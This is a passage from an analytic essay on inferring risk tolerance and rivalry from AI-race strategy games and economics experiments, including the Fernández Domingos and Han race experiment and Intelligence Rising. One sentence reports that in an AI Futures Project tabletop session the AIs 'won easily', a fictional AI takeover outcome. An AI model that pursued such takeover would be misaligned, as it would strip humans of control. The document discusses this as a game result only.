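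Quantal regret can be applied to the invented race by treating the ten teams as one player who chooses ten times, using average payoffs, and initially giving all positive values of D/V equal weight. If 7 of the 10 choices are Unsafe and λ is 100 (roughly the value from Nisan and Noti's rule of thumb for payoffs this small), the estimate of D/V is about 0.81, compared with 0.48 from the logit rule with k = 10. The estimates from these ten choices differ widely even though both methods assume that people more often make mistakes that lose them little payoff than mistakes that lose them a lot.

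Selten and Chmura's players made 200 choices each, while a team in Intelligence Rising may face the deployment decision only once. Calculating regret also requires knowing what the other option would have earned. In a matrix game the payoff table lists this, but in a facilitated exercise somebody would have to judge what would have happened if the team had waited, and the estimate would depend on that judgment.

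### Designing the game so that the numbers can be recovered

The most direct way to deal with the problem of beliefs is to ask players what they expect. Manski recommends measuring expectations as probabilities, the form in which the theory uses them. *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population* (Bellemare, Kröger and Van Soest, 2008) did this with a large representative sample of the Dutch population. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. A generous offer might come from fairness or from fear of a refusal, so the researchers asked proposers how likely they thought various responses were. They combined the answers with the offers to estimate how much people dislike unequal outcomes.

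Asking the same question would help distinguish between the two accounts of the invented race. If teams write down 10% when the figure in the rules is 20%, the analyst uses 10% and gets 1.43. Their answers will be noisy too. A team that has already decided to deploy may persuade itself that a low number is right, so the facilitator should ask before the team chooses.

Varying the payoffs can also help separate preferences from beliefs. Aguirregabiria and Xie (2016), in *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data*, study experiments in which people play a set of similar games with different amounts of money at stake, and ask when preferences and beliefs can be inferred separately from the choices. In the invented race, changing the prize can separate the two, although changing the risk could not. If the prize is half as large, disaster is as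 bad as before, and the stated risk is 20%, players who believe the rules, with a D/V of 0.42, will choose Unsafe about 52% of the time, while players who halve the risks, with a D/V of 1.43, will do so about 45% of the time.

The difference is real but small, and detecting it would take many teams. This approach also assumes that players discount only the risk and accept the stated chances of winning. An organiser can halve a cash prize, but there is no obvious way to halve how much "winning" an AI race on behalf of the United States matters to a volunteer. For most strategy games, asking players about their beliefs looks like the better method.

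It also helps to test the whole procedure on simulated players before inviting real ones. The analyst writes a program that plays the game with, say, a D/V of 0.42 and a k of 8.7, feeds the resulting choices to the estimation method, and checks whether the method recovers those values. If it doesn't, the design won't work on people either. In the invented race, this test would reveal the problem of beliefs, as long as the analyst also simulated some players who halve the risks. It would also show how widely the estimates vary with only 20 teams. It can't show whether real people follow the logit rule, because the simulated players are programmed to follow it.

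If none of this is possible, an analyst can at least report a range. If players might have believed the risk was anywhere from half to one and a half times the stated level, the data from the invented race are consistent with any D/V from about 0.08 to 1.43. That range is wide, but it rules out teams for whom disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good.

### Habits in the beer game

People have estimated parameters from role-playing games for decades. A classic example is the Beer Distribution Game, which MIT developed to teach management students. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they order beer from the next player up the chain, and the beer takes several weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case of unfilled orders costs $1. Every player puts $1 in a pot, and the team with the lowest costs wins the pot.

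Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, started with records of 48 games, threw out those with serious bookkeeping errors, and was left with 11 games and 44 players. He supposed that each player orders enough to meet expected demand, plus a correction:

correction = α × (target − beer in stock − β × beer on order)

Here α is how quickly the player tries to close a gap, and β is how much of the beer already on order she takes into account. Each player has two other parameters, the target and how quickly she updates her forecast of demand. Sterman estimated all four by finding the values for which the predicted orders came closest to the player's actual orders.

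The rule explained 71% of the variation in orders on average, and less than half for only 6 of the 44 players. The average β was 0.34, while the best value was 1, so players were ignoring about two-thirds of the beer they had already ordered. They ordered it again, and eventually the warehouses filled up. Teams' costs were on average ten times what the same rule could have achieved with good parameters.

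One of the four parameters, which describes how players update their forecasts, could not be determined for two-thirds of them because their incoming orders varied too little. Customer demand in the game jumps from four cases a week to eight and stays there. As a check, Sterman simulated the game on a computer with the estimated rules in place of the players. The simulated costs explained 40% of the variation in the real ones, which is respectable but well below the fit to individual orders.

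This is encouraging for anyone hoping to learn from strategy games, since the beer game also involves several players, delays and shouting, and is played by executives as well as students. But each player made about 30 decisions of the same kind and wrote them all down. Players were also told to minimise costs, so Sterman estimated how they pursued that goal rather than what they wanted. An analyst who assumed that they ordered optimally, and inferred their preferences from their orders, might have concluded that they preferred large inventories. A race modeler could easily make the same mistake by treating every rushed deployment as a sign of how much the team wants to win.

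### Risk aversion in laboratory games

Goeree and colleagues estimated a preference, risk aversion, using a game they designed for the purpose. Each player had a safe option, paying $1.60 or $2.00, and a risky one, paying $3.70 or $0.10, depending on what the other player did. They proved that if players cared only about average winnings, the player in one of the two roles would take the risky option at least half the time in any QRE, however noisy the choices were. In the experiment, players in that role took it 35% of the time overall, and less than half the time in each of the six sessions. Risk aversion could explain this low rate, but noise alone could not.

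The estimate of r was 0.44 for this game, and 0.42 and 0.43 for two sets of games from earlier experiments. A player with an r of 0.44 would accept a sure $1.34 in place of an even chance of $3.70 or 10 cents, which is worth $1.90 on average. When the participants chose between lotteries with the same payoffs and no opponent, their choices implied a somewhat lower r of 0.31.

This close agreement suggests that a preference estimated in one game can carry over to another. The noise did not carry over. Its estimated size differed by a factor of 15 between the three sets of games, which Goeree and colleagues suspect was due to differences in payoff scales, participants and procedures. So a modeler shouldn't take k from someone else's experiment to estimate D/V from a single decision.

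There are two further reasons for caution. A different theory, in which people misjudge probabilities but are not averse to risk, fitted one set of games almost as well, although it required distortions opposite to those psychologists usually find. Goeree and colleagues also warn against extending their estimates to losses or large gains. Their players could win a few dollars a round, whereas a race model requires an estimate of how people weigh an enormous prize against a catastrophe.

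### Research races

The closest of these studies in subject matter, *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010), is about companies racing to innovate. Participants competed in research races with several prizes, uncertain progress and no fixed end. In theory, small changes to the parameters determine whether the rivals keep competing or one of them takes a permanent lead and research declines. The players' strategies were far less sensitive to the parameters, and in most versions of the experiment one player ended up with an entrenched lead.

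If behavior hardly changes when a parameter changes, an analyst who works backward from the standard theory will get nearly the same estimate for races that were quite different. Breitmoser and colleagues extended quantal response equilibrium (QRE) to this kind of continuing race and found it "qualitatively and largely quantitatively consistent" with the players' behavior.

Choice noise can also explain behavior that looks like a preference. Players invested most when they were close together. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, a more recent experiment, likewise found the most effort among players who were tied, then among leaders, and the least among those who were behind. The 2008 version of the study by Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, concludes that this pattern has little to do with rivalry and that quantal response can explain it. If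 so, a modeler who left out choice noise might mistake the pattern for rivalry and set the enmity parameter too high.

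## A paid experiment built on a race model

In the research races above, players decide how much to invest, and nothing they do can cause an accident. Zizzo ran an early experiment of this kind, *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), to test a theory from Harris and Vickers's 1987 paper of the same title. In that theory, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Zizzo found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were still in contention, and that investment mostly did not vary with the gap as predicted.

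Fernández Domingos and Han gave players a choice between safe and unsafe development, and paid them according to how the race turned out. Their experiment is probably the most direct test so far of an AI race model on human players. It also had hundreds of players, fixed options and a log of every move, which the published records of strategy games lack.

### The rules

The experiment adapts the model by Han and colleagues. Two strangers, matched online, each play a company in a "technological race" (the instructions don't mention AI). In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Each company also earns something in every round:

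| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These payoffs come from the original model. The companies share a benefit of b = 4 in proportion to their speeds, and a Safe company pays a cost of c = 1. A Safe company facing an Unsafe one therefore gets 4 × 1/2.5 − 1 = 0.6. Unsafe earns 1.4 units more than Safe whatever the rival does.

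The race ends after a random number of rounds, not at a finishing line. It lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average length is nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end wins 100 units, worth £2. If the players are level, they get 50 each.

Only a winner or joint winner can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything she has earned in the race. The probability of a setback is a cap multiplied by the share of rounds in which she played Unsafe. The cap is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment (the version of the game that a pair played). With a cap of 60%, a winner who played Unsafe in six rounds out of nine has a 40% chance of losing everything.

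Since every Unsafe move is worth an extra half step, whoever plays Unsafe more often wins the whole prize, even if the difference is a single move. A player who loses the race runs no risk, no matter how often she played Unsafe.

The experiment recorded nearly all of the five items that an analyst needs for each choice, but not the players' beliefs. Players knew the rules, and their screens showed both sides' previous moves and current progress. But Fernández Domingos and Han did not ask them during the race what they expected their rival to do. A survey afterwards asked whether they had expected the rival to choose Safe or Unsafe more often, but the answers were free text, which the public dataset leaves out.

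### The level of risk made little difference

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 27 failed a comprehension test five times, 87 ran out of time before the race, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis is of how players respond to earlier moves, so it uses only the 2,888 decisions that 338 people from 172 pairs made from the second round onward.

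| Risk cap | Players analysed | Average share of Unsafe choices | Players from South Africa | Dates of data collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 67 | November 2024 and July 2025 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 24 | June and July 2024 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 58 | August and October 2024 |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a comparison between the 60% and 90% caps, publicly committing to it before they collected any data. They predicted more Safe play at 90% but found practically no difference. The standardised effect size was d = −0.027, and researchers usually call even 0.2 small. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the data are still consistent with a real difference of up to about six percentage points in either direction, which would be a small response to raising the cap by half.

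They added the 10% treatment later, after seeing that many players opened with Unsafe and then reacted to their rival. An updated version of their model predicted clearer differences at a lower risk. Unsafe play was indeed about eight points more common at 10% than at the higher caps. (One figure caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the summary table and the test statistics agree with each other.)

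It is hard to tell how much of this gap is due to the risk. The 10% treatment ran after the other two, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% at the 60% cap. The gap is significant in simple tests, with p just under 0.05 after correction, but those tests assume that the two players in a pair are independent, although they influence each other. In a regression that accounts for this, and for age, sex, nationality and attitude to gambles, the 10% cap does not differ significantly from either of the others.

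Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that after the first round, the history of the race matters more than the cap. That may be true, but it can't explain the missing effect, because this regression contains no information about the history.

### Attitudes to gambles did not predict Unsafe play

Before the race, each participant chose one of six coin flips for real money. The safest paid 28 units on either side. The second paid 24 or 36, the third 20 or 44, and so on up to 2 or 70 for the sixth. The average payout rises up to the fifth option and is the same for the sixth, so only someone who likes risk has a reason to pick the sixth.

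Players who picked the riskier coin flips did not play Unsafe more often, as they should have if people carry the same risk tolerance from one decision to another. In the full regression, each step towards a riskier gamble changed the log-odds of Unsafe by −0.023, with a standard error of 0.031. The estimate is slightly in the opposite direction to the one expected, and even at the upper end of its margin of error, moving from the safest gamble to the riskiest would add only about five percentage points of Unsafe play.

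Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Humans Are More Diverse*, mainly to compare people with language models playing the game. They found a correlation of −0.015 between gamble choice and the share of Unsafe moves. When they refitted the regression, the coefficients were within 0.002 of the originals. Fernández Domingos and Han are co-authors, so this is a check on the calculations more than an independent replication.

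### Players followed their rival's last move

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the rival had played Unsafe in the previous round. If the player had played Safe in that round, the rival's Unsafe move multiplied her odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607 in the full regression), which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. If she had also played Unsafe, it multiplied the odds by about 2.7.

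Fernández Domingos and Han found this result in an exploratory analysis, which they ran after their preregistered hypotheses had failed. Their preregistered regression gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. In that regression, the coefficient falls to 0.282, which corresponds to odds about 1.3 times higher, and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057).

They also warn that the coefficient may not measure cause and effect. If a player is reckless from the start, her Unsafe moves may provoke her rival into playing Unsafe. Her next Unsafe move then follows his, and the regression would count it as a response to him, although she would have made it anyway. Including her first move, which predicts later play to some extent, only partly solves the problem. The preregistered version could instead understate the response, since a pair's general level of Unsafe play may itself result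 from the two players copying each other.

An experiment with a computer-controlled rival that plays Safe and Unsafe on a random schedule would settle whether players tend to match their rival. Until someone runs it, it seems likely that they do, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

Even the full regression explains very little of what players did. Its pseudo R² is 0.04, whereas values between 0.2 and 0.4 count as an excellent fit. Someone who knew only the overall rate of Unsafe play would give a typical choice a probability of about 51%, and the regression raises this to about 52%.

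### Does falling behind drive Unsafe play?

The paper's title is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, but the regressions support this claim only in part. They let the effect of race position depend on what both players did in the previous round. Adding up the published coefficients gives the effect of being one step further ahead:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe per step ahead |
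|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −26% |
| Only the rival played Unsafe | −7% |
| Only the player herself played Unsafe | +19% |
| Both played Unsafe | +23% |

After two Safe moves, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. This effect is just significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the effect reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again. A simpler regression, with a single effect of position for all situations, gives a slightly positive coefficient, so if anything, players who were ahead played Unsafe slightly more often.

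Pham and colleagues also sorted the human players into four types by how they played, and only 5.6% were in the "catch-up" group. They describe the sorting as noisy, so the exact percentage doesn't mean much.

The title could still be right, because the rules of the game make a catch-up effect hard to detect. By definition, the player who is ahead has played Unsafe more often. Reckless players therefore tend to be ahead, which makes leading look like a cause of recklessness and could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. Pham and colleagues describe this problem for language models, and it applies equally to people.

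Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning positions. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* did this for research races by starting some players ahead of others. Those who started behind won less often, and followers invested the least. But effort costs money in that game, so a follower saves by giving up. In the AI race, by contrast, a player who is certain to lose earns an extra 1.4 units a round by playing Unsafe and can't suffer a setback, so even a timid player who doesn't mind falling behind should choose it.

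This matters for the paper's policy advice, which is to reduce competitive pressure. As Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, every treatment had the same rival and the same prize, so the experiment never varied competitive pressure. A version in which people develop the technology alone, or for a smaller prize, would test the advice directly.

### What a calibration would give

Suppose a modeler wanted to extract one value for risk tolerance from these races. The simplest approach is to compare two players, one who always plays Safe and one who always plays Unsafe. Over nine rounds, their average earnings are:

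| Risk cap | Always Unsafe, against an always-Safe rival | Always Safe, against an always-Safe rival | Always Unsafe, against an always-Unsafe rival | Always Safe, against an always-Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Against a Safe rival, Unsafe is much better than Safe at 10%, somewhat worse at 60% and far worse at 90%. Unsafe play only fell from 64% to 56% and stayed there, though a population with one fixed risk tolerance should have changed its behavior a lot between treatments.

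In all three treatments the players were not far from an even split. Unless choice noise is very large, the logit rule then implies that the two options were worth nearly the same to them. We can work out how risk-averse a player would have to be for this to hold. With the earlier formula for the value of money, in which r measures risk aversion, a player facing a Safe rival is indifferent when

(1 − cap) × 121.6^(1−r) = 59^(1−r)

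Here 121.6 is what an always-Unsafe winner collects if she avoids a setback. Solving for r, and doing the same for an always-Unsafe rival, gives:

| Risk cap | r, if players expect a Safe rival | r, if players expect an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 60% | −0.27 | 0.64 |
| 90% | −2.18 | 0.09 |

A negative r describes someone who enjoys risk. If players expected a Safe rival, those in the 10% treatment would take one unit for certain over a coin flip for 100 units, while those in the 90% treatment would turn down 80 units for the same coin flip. Participants who signed up through the same website surely do not differ that much in their attitude to risk.

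The values for an Unsafe rival are less absurd, but they still fall steeply as the cap rises. The gap between the columns also shows how much the values depend on beliefs that nobody recorded. At the 60% cap, the same behavior could come from people who are slightly risk-seeking or quite risk-averse.

The gamble task suggests another value of r. The most common choice overall was the coin flip for 20 or 44 units, which is the best option for someone with an r between about 0.7 and 1.2. Choices in the race at the 10% cap suggest roughly the same range. But at the 90% cap, someone with this r should not always play Unsafe, whichever rival she expects.

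This calibration compares only always playing Safe with always playing Unsafe, but real players can mix the two. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds wins the race. At the 90% cap, that move carries a setback risk of only 10% and earns 99 units on average, far more than either strategy in the table. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, the best reply at 90% is to play Safe once and Unsafe afterwards. The player then loses by half a step but keeps 16.6 units with no risk, whereas a tie would be worth only 6.8. A sensible player's choices therefore depend on how close the race is and what she expects her rival to do, so it would be a mistake to treat each Unsafe move as a sign of how much risk she likes.

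The second example also shows how much the experiment differs from a race with catastrophic stakes. Losing on purpose is safe in the experiment because a setback hurts only the company that suffers it. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the catastrophe harms everyone, including firms that stayed out of the race. Fernández Domingos and Han list this focus on private risk among the experiment's limitations, along with the race being short and simple.

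### A model that fits by adding noise

Fernández Domingos and Han interpret their results using their own model, in which a simulated population chooses among four strategies. One strategy always plays Safe and another always plays Unsafe. The third opens with Safe and the fourth with Unsafe, and both then copy the rival's previous move. Simulated players tend to adopt whichever strategies earn more. A parameter β, which works like k in the logit rule, sets how strongly they respond to differences in earnings.

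When β is 2, so that earnings matter a great deal, the model predicts a sharp switch. Pham and colleagues report predicted Unsafe play of 99% at the 10% cap, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Participants in the experiment showed no such switch. The model fits their choices best when β is 0.01 and simulated players also switch to a random strategy 5% of the time. At that β, a simulated player who compares her strategy with one that earns 50 units more, half the prize, adopts the better one only 62% of the time.

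The fitted model reproduces the general pattern, with more Unsafe play at 10% and little difference between 60% and 90%. But it was matched to only three treatment-level figures, and Fernández Domingos and Han chose the four strategies after seeing how people had played. The added 10% treatment is better evidence because the prediction came before the results. Still, almost any model in which people dislike losing money would predict more Unsafe play when the risk is low.

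Breitmoser and colleagues also assumed noisy choices to fit their research races. Assuming a lot of noise lets a modeler avoid using a different r in each treatment, but the noisier the choices, the less the modeler can learn about r from them.

### Is risk tolerance a stable trait?

Race models that include a risk tolerance parameter usually hold it fixed while the modeler changes the rules or the number of rivals. This makes sense only if a company's risk tolerance stays roughly the same when the situation changes. In the experiment, players' risk tolerance did not carry over from the gamble to the race, or from one risk cap to another.

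The gamble may be a poor measure of risk preference. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled data on 358 measures of risk preference from more than 579,000 people. Tasks such as lotteries had an average reliability of 0.25, where 1 would mean no random error, while questions about people's general willingness to take risks reached 0.61. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020) note in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* that researchers have not agreed on which task most accurately measures an individual's risk preference.

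Random error in the gamble would weaken its correlation with behavior in the race, but it probably can't explain the whole result. If the gamble's reliability were 0.25, the observed correlation would be half the true one. The observed correlation is −0.015, with a margin of error of about 0.11. Even if both are doubled to correct for the error, the true correlation is unlikely to be much above 0.2.

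More fundamentally, different measures of risk preference barely agree with each other. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 between them, and poor reliability explained almost none of the disagreement. Someone who drives fast may well buy plenty of insurance. However, *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* describes a study by Frey and colleagues (2017), who gave people 39 scales and found a general factor of risk preference behind the weak correlations. In the race data, Pham and colleagues found that gamble choices differed between groups of players with different patterns of moves, although those choices did not predict the total amount of Unsafe play. So a trait may exist, but a single coin flip is a bad way to measure it, and its influence on a race may be small.

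This seems to conflict with the laboratory games of Goeree and colleagues, which gave similar values of r in several settings. But those studies compared group averages, and an average can stay the same even if the people who are cautious in one game are bold in the next. A modeler who wants the risk tolerance of one company run by a handful of people also needs individual differences to carry over from one setting to another.

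For repeated races, players' response to a rival's last move may be a more useful estimate from the experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that similar tit-for-tat behavior is common in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, where measured risk preferences also tend to predict little. The Armstrong race is one-shot, so it can't include such a response, but a model with rounds can. Modelers who include it should try both published estimates, since the odds of a player choosing Unsafe after a rival does so rise by a factor of 1.8 in one regression and 1.3 in the other.

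## What players stand to gain or lose

Fernández Domingos and Han paid the winner of each race £2, but in most strategy games players earn nothing for winning and lose nothing in a disaster, even human extinction. An analyst has to know what players thought they could gain or lose before inferring from such a gamble what they value.

### How payment controls preferences

A procedure is incentive compatible if people do best for themselves by choosing as they truly prefer. Economists usually try to achieve this by paying participants according to their choices. Vernon Smith set out the theory behind this practice, induced-value theory, in *Experimental economics* (1976) and developed it further in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980).

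The theory assumes that people prefer more money to less, as long as getting it takes no extra effort. Suppose an experimenter promises a buyer R(q) dollars for q worthless tokens, which she must buy at p dollars each. Whatever she thinks of tokens, she now wants to make R(q) − pq as large as possible, so she buys until one more token would bring in less than p. The experimenter chose R, so he knows her demand for tokens. He doesn't need to know how much she enjoys money, only that she wants more of it. Smith compares the tokens to shares, which people value because they carry a claim to money.

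A race also involves risk, and a cautious player may turn down a gamble that pays well on average. Experimenters can get around this by paying in chances of a single prize. In the invented race from earlier, they could give a team a 100% chance of £50 for winning, a 60% chance for losing, and no chance after a disaster. According to the standard theory of choice under risk, a player who wants the £50 should maximise her overall chance of getting it. Winning is 40 percentage points better than losing, and disaster is 60 worse than losing, so D/V is 1.5. She should play Unsafe until the risk of disaster passes 14%.

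Suppose that real players keep playing Unsafe until the risk reaches 20%, as if their D/V were 0.9. The gap between 0.9 and the 1.5 set by the experimenter shows that they misjudged the odds, enjoyed winning, or cared about something other than the £50. But it doesn't measure how much the US government wants to win an AI race. A paid game can test how people pursue a goal they are given, but not how much a real government or company values that goal.

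Smith also warns that payment never fully controls participants' motives, because they may care about the effort of deciding, the outcome itself and what others earn. In his auction experiments, he therefore paid a commission of five cents per trade to make small trades worth the effort. Experimenters usually keep each participant's earnings private to limit envy and generosity.

Smith notes that players in unpaid role-play may still care about make-believe profits, and if they prefer more of them to less, this pushes them in the same direction as real money would. But he expects unpaid results to depend more than paid ones on who runs the session, who takes part and how hard the task is.

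### Assigned preferences

If the designers of a strategy game assign preferences to players through scoring rules, payments or role instructions, estimates from the players' choices will only recover those assigned preferences. If the designers don't assign preferences, players have no material reason to choose as the real actors they represent would.

A game's scoring rule can give players preferences that nobody intended. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when the designers of Intelligence Rising moved the game online, they added formal victory conditions for each team and loss conditions that apply to all teams collectively. A player who takes the victory conditions literally and cares only about whether her team meets them would see a rival's victory and a global catastrophe as equally bad, because her team fails to win in both cases. Her D/V would be 0 and her enmity would be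 1, so in the invented race she would play Unsafe at any risk up to 50%.

If the rules instead gave a team one point for winning, none for losing to a rival, and minus three for a collective loss, the same player would have a D/V of 3 and stop at 8%. An analyst comparing the two versions might conclude that the second group of players was much more cautious, even though only the scoring had changed.

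The players of Intelligence Rising were probably not this literal. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly rather than explicitly zero-sum, so players must have supplied some of the rivalry themselves, though it is hard to know how much. No team accepted the facilitator's offer to delay deployment for safety. The players may have been expressing a view about AI companies, or just trying to meet their victory conditions.

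Role instructions can assign preferences too. In one session of the AI Futures Project's exercise, the organisers told the China team to treat both the risk of human extinction and American dominance of AI as unacceptable. The AIs won easily. In an earlier session with a similar scenario, it was the US government that took the risk seriously. It led an international pause, and the humans won. Players may learn something about leverage by comparing the sessions, since China had little to offer the United States in exchange for a pause. The comparison isn't evidence of how much the Chinese government fears extinction, because the organisers decided that in advance.

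The instruction to the China team also leaves out how much extinction risk China would accept to prevent American dominance, which is the most important number for a race model. If both outcomes are unacceptable and the player can't avoid both, she has to weigh them herself. Her choice then reflects both the organisers' instruction and her own judgment, and nobody can tell from the choice alone how much each contributed.

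Assigned preferences are still useful for estimating other things. If designers fix D/V at 1.5 and tell the players so, they can measure how noisy the players' choices are, or how players respond to a rival's last move.

### What changes when the stakes are imaginary

If the designers leave preferences open, even players who sincerely try to choose as a government would face different stakes from the government's.

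Players lose nothing when a game ends in disaster, and they may enjoy the disaster more than the rest of the game. This is likely to make the estimate of D too small, and so make players look too tolerant of risk. Contests for money provide some related evidence. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) describes an experiment in which participants who had earned their starting money spent less of it on trying to win than participants who had received it as a gift. Players in a strategy game are also given their countries rather than earning them, which may make them more willing to gamble with them.

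Players also enjoy winning for its own sake. This makes V too large, which raises the estimates of both enmity and risk tolerance.

Both distortions therefore push D/V down. Suppose a real government has a D/V of 2, so it would accept a risk of disaster of up to 12% in the invented race. A player who shares its values, but finds a disaster in the game only half as bad, would accept up to 19%. If she also gets pleasure from winning, worth 0.4 times V, she would accept up to 23%, almost twice the government's limit. The D/V estimated from her choices would be 0.71, and that estimate would not separate the effects of the two distortions.

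The end of the game has a less predictable effect, because it cuts off whatever would have happened later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm accepts a risk of about 2% for 2% more profit, because a disaster would end all its future profits. If only one turn remained after the current one, it should accept about 4%, and on the last turn it should accept any risk. For the same reason, a player has little to fear from breaking a treaty just before the game ends. These effects tend to make players look more reckless and less trustworthy than the actors they represent.

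The game also ends before the winner can enjoy decades of technological leadership. If a player thinks about what victory would bring, rather than the moment of victory, this could make V too small. D/V would stay the same if V and D shrank in the same proportion. In most sessions, though, the net effect is probably to make players more reckless, because the facilitator announces who won but nobody plays out the aftermath of a broken treaty. Ending the game at random, as Fernández Domingos and Han did, prevents players from planning for a known last turn, but they still don't play out the aftermath.

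### Paying to win nothing

The pleasure of winning is the easiest of these distortions to measure. In *Impulsive Behavior in Competition*, Sheremeta (2016) had 184 undergraduates compete in pairs for an $8 prize. Each student's chance of winning was her bid divided by the sum of the two bids, and both students paid their bids regardless of who won.

With a prize v, a student who bids a against a rival's bid of b earns v × a/(a + b) − a on average. These earnings are highest when v × b/(a + b)² = 1, so if both students bid the same amount, each bids v/4. With a prize of $8, students who cared only about money should therefore have bid $2. They bid $3.62 on average, 79% of them bid more than $2, and their average profit was 38 cents instead of $2.

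Sheremeta then repeated the contest with a prize of $0. The students knew they would have to pay their bids and that the winner would receive nothing except the news of having won. Even so, 47% of them bid. Those who bid more when the prize was $0 also tended to bid more for the $8 prize (a correlation of 0.31).

If winning is worth an extra w dollars to each student, the equilibrium bid becomes (v + w)/4. A typical bid of 50 cents for the worthless prize would imply that w is $2, which would raise the predicted bid for the $8 prize from $2 to $2.50. For w to explain the whole average bid of $3.62, it would have to be about $6.50.

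The pleasure of winning can't be the full explanation, however. At least a third of the students bid more than $2 for the $8 prize but nothing for the worthless one. Some of the bids for the worthless prize probably came from confusion, since students who answered more questions about the rules correctly bid less. Other students may have bid because they felt the experimenter expected it. When Sheremeta put all the explanations into one analysis, only impulsiveness, measured by a short test of trick questions, remained significant.

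Overbidding can't replace the zero-prize round as a measure of w, because it also depends on how much room the bid limit leaves for mistakes. In an earlier experiment that Sheremeta describes, groups of four competed for a prize of 120, for which the equilibrium bid is 22.5. Participants who could bid up to 60 bid 29.3 on average, and those who could bid up to 40 bid 21.0. Attributing the entire difference from 22.5 to feelings about winning would imply that winning was worth an extra 36 to participants with the higher limit and −8 to those with the lower one.

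A race game could include a zero-prize round in the same way, with no reward for winning and a disaster as bad as before. In the invented race, a player who cares about winning for its own sake would play Unsafe in this round as long as q is below 0.3w/(0.6w + D). If players stop playing Unsafe when q reaches 15%, then w/D = 0.15/(0.3 − 0.6 × 0.15), or about 0.71.

The earlier estimate of 0.42 for D/V is really an estimate of D/(V + w), because players in the ordinary rounds played for both the prize and the pleasure. Its inverse, (V + w)/D, is 2.38. Subtracting 0.71 for w/D leaves 1.67 for V/D, so the corrected D/V is 0.6. The highest risk that players would accept for the prize alone falls from 29% to 25%.

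In a facilitated game, the organisers can't set the prize to zero, but they could write a scenario in which coming first brings no advantage, perhaps because every country will receive the same technology the next day. A team that still cuts safety to finish first values winning itself. The correction assumes that players enjoy winning equally in both rounds, but Sheremeta points out that their enjoyment may depend on the size of the prize or the number of competitors.

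Correcting for players' enjoyment of winning could also remove too much. Presidents and chief executives presumably enjoy winning too, and that may be why some of them got their jobs. If a real leader would run extra risks just to beat a rival, the value of winning should include that motive. The modeler should therefore report estimates with and without the correction.

### Real money and imaginary money

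Players in a strategy game make hypothetical choices about enormous stakes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky defended the use of hypothetical questions in 1979, assuming that people often know how they would behave and have no special reason to hide it. Researchers have since tested how well answers to such questions match choices about large sums of real money.

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave people ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher payoff rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about average winnings would pick the safer lottery four times and then switch. Holt and Laury then multiplied all the payoffs by 20, sometimes for real money and sometimes hypothetically.

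| Payoffs | Participants who chose the safer lottery six or more times |
|---|---|
| A few dollars, real | 40% |
| 20 times as large, hypothetical | 40% |
| 20 times as large, real | 62% |

Holt and Laury found that people became far more cautious when offered larger sums of real money, but chose much as they had for a few dollars when the larger sums were imaginary. The pattern was similar when they raised the payoffs to 50 and 90 times the original. Only 37 people took part in those sessions because they were expensive to run, with participants earning about $225 each on average at the highest payoffs.

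Participants always made the low-stakes choices before the high-stakes ones, so practice could have contributed to the change. In a follow-up, Holt and Laury collected new data without this problem and again found that people became more cautious as real payoffs grew. If strategy games work the same way, players will accept more risk than they would with real stakes.

A more recent experiment is kinder to hypothetical choices. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, worked with 955 students in Nairobi, where large incentives cost less. They used a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953:

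- In one choice, a person can take a sum X for certain. The alternative is a 10% chance of five times X, an 89% chance of X and a 1% chance of nothing.
- In the other choice, she has either an 11% chance of X or a 10% chance of five times X.

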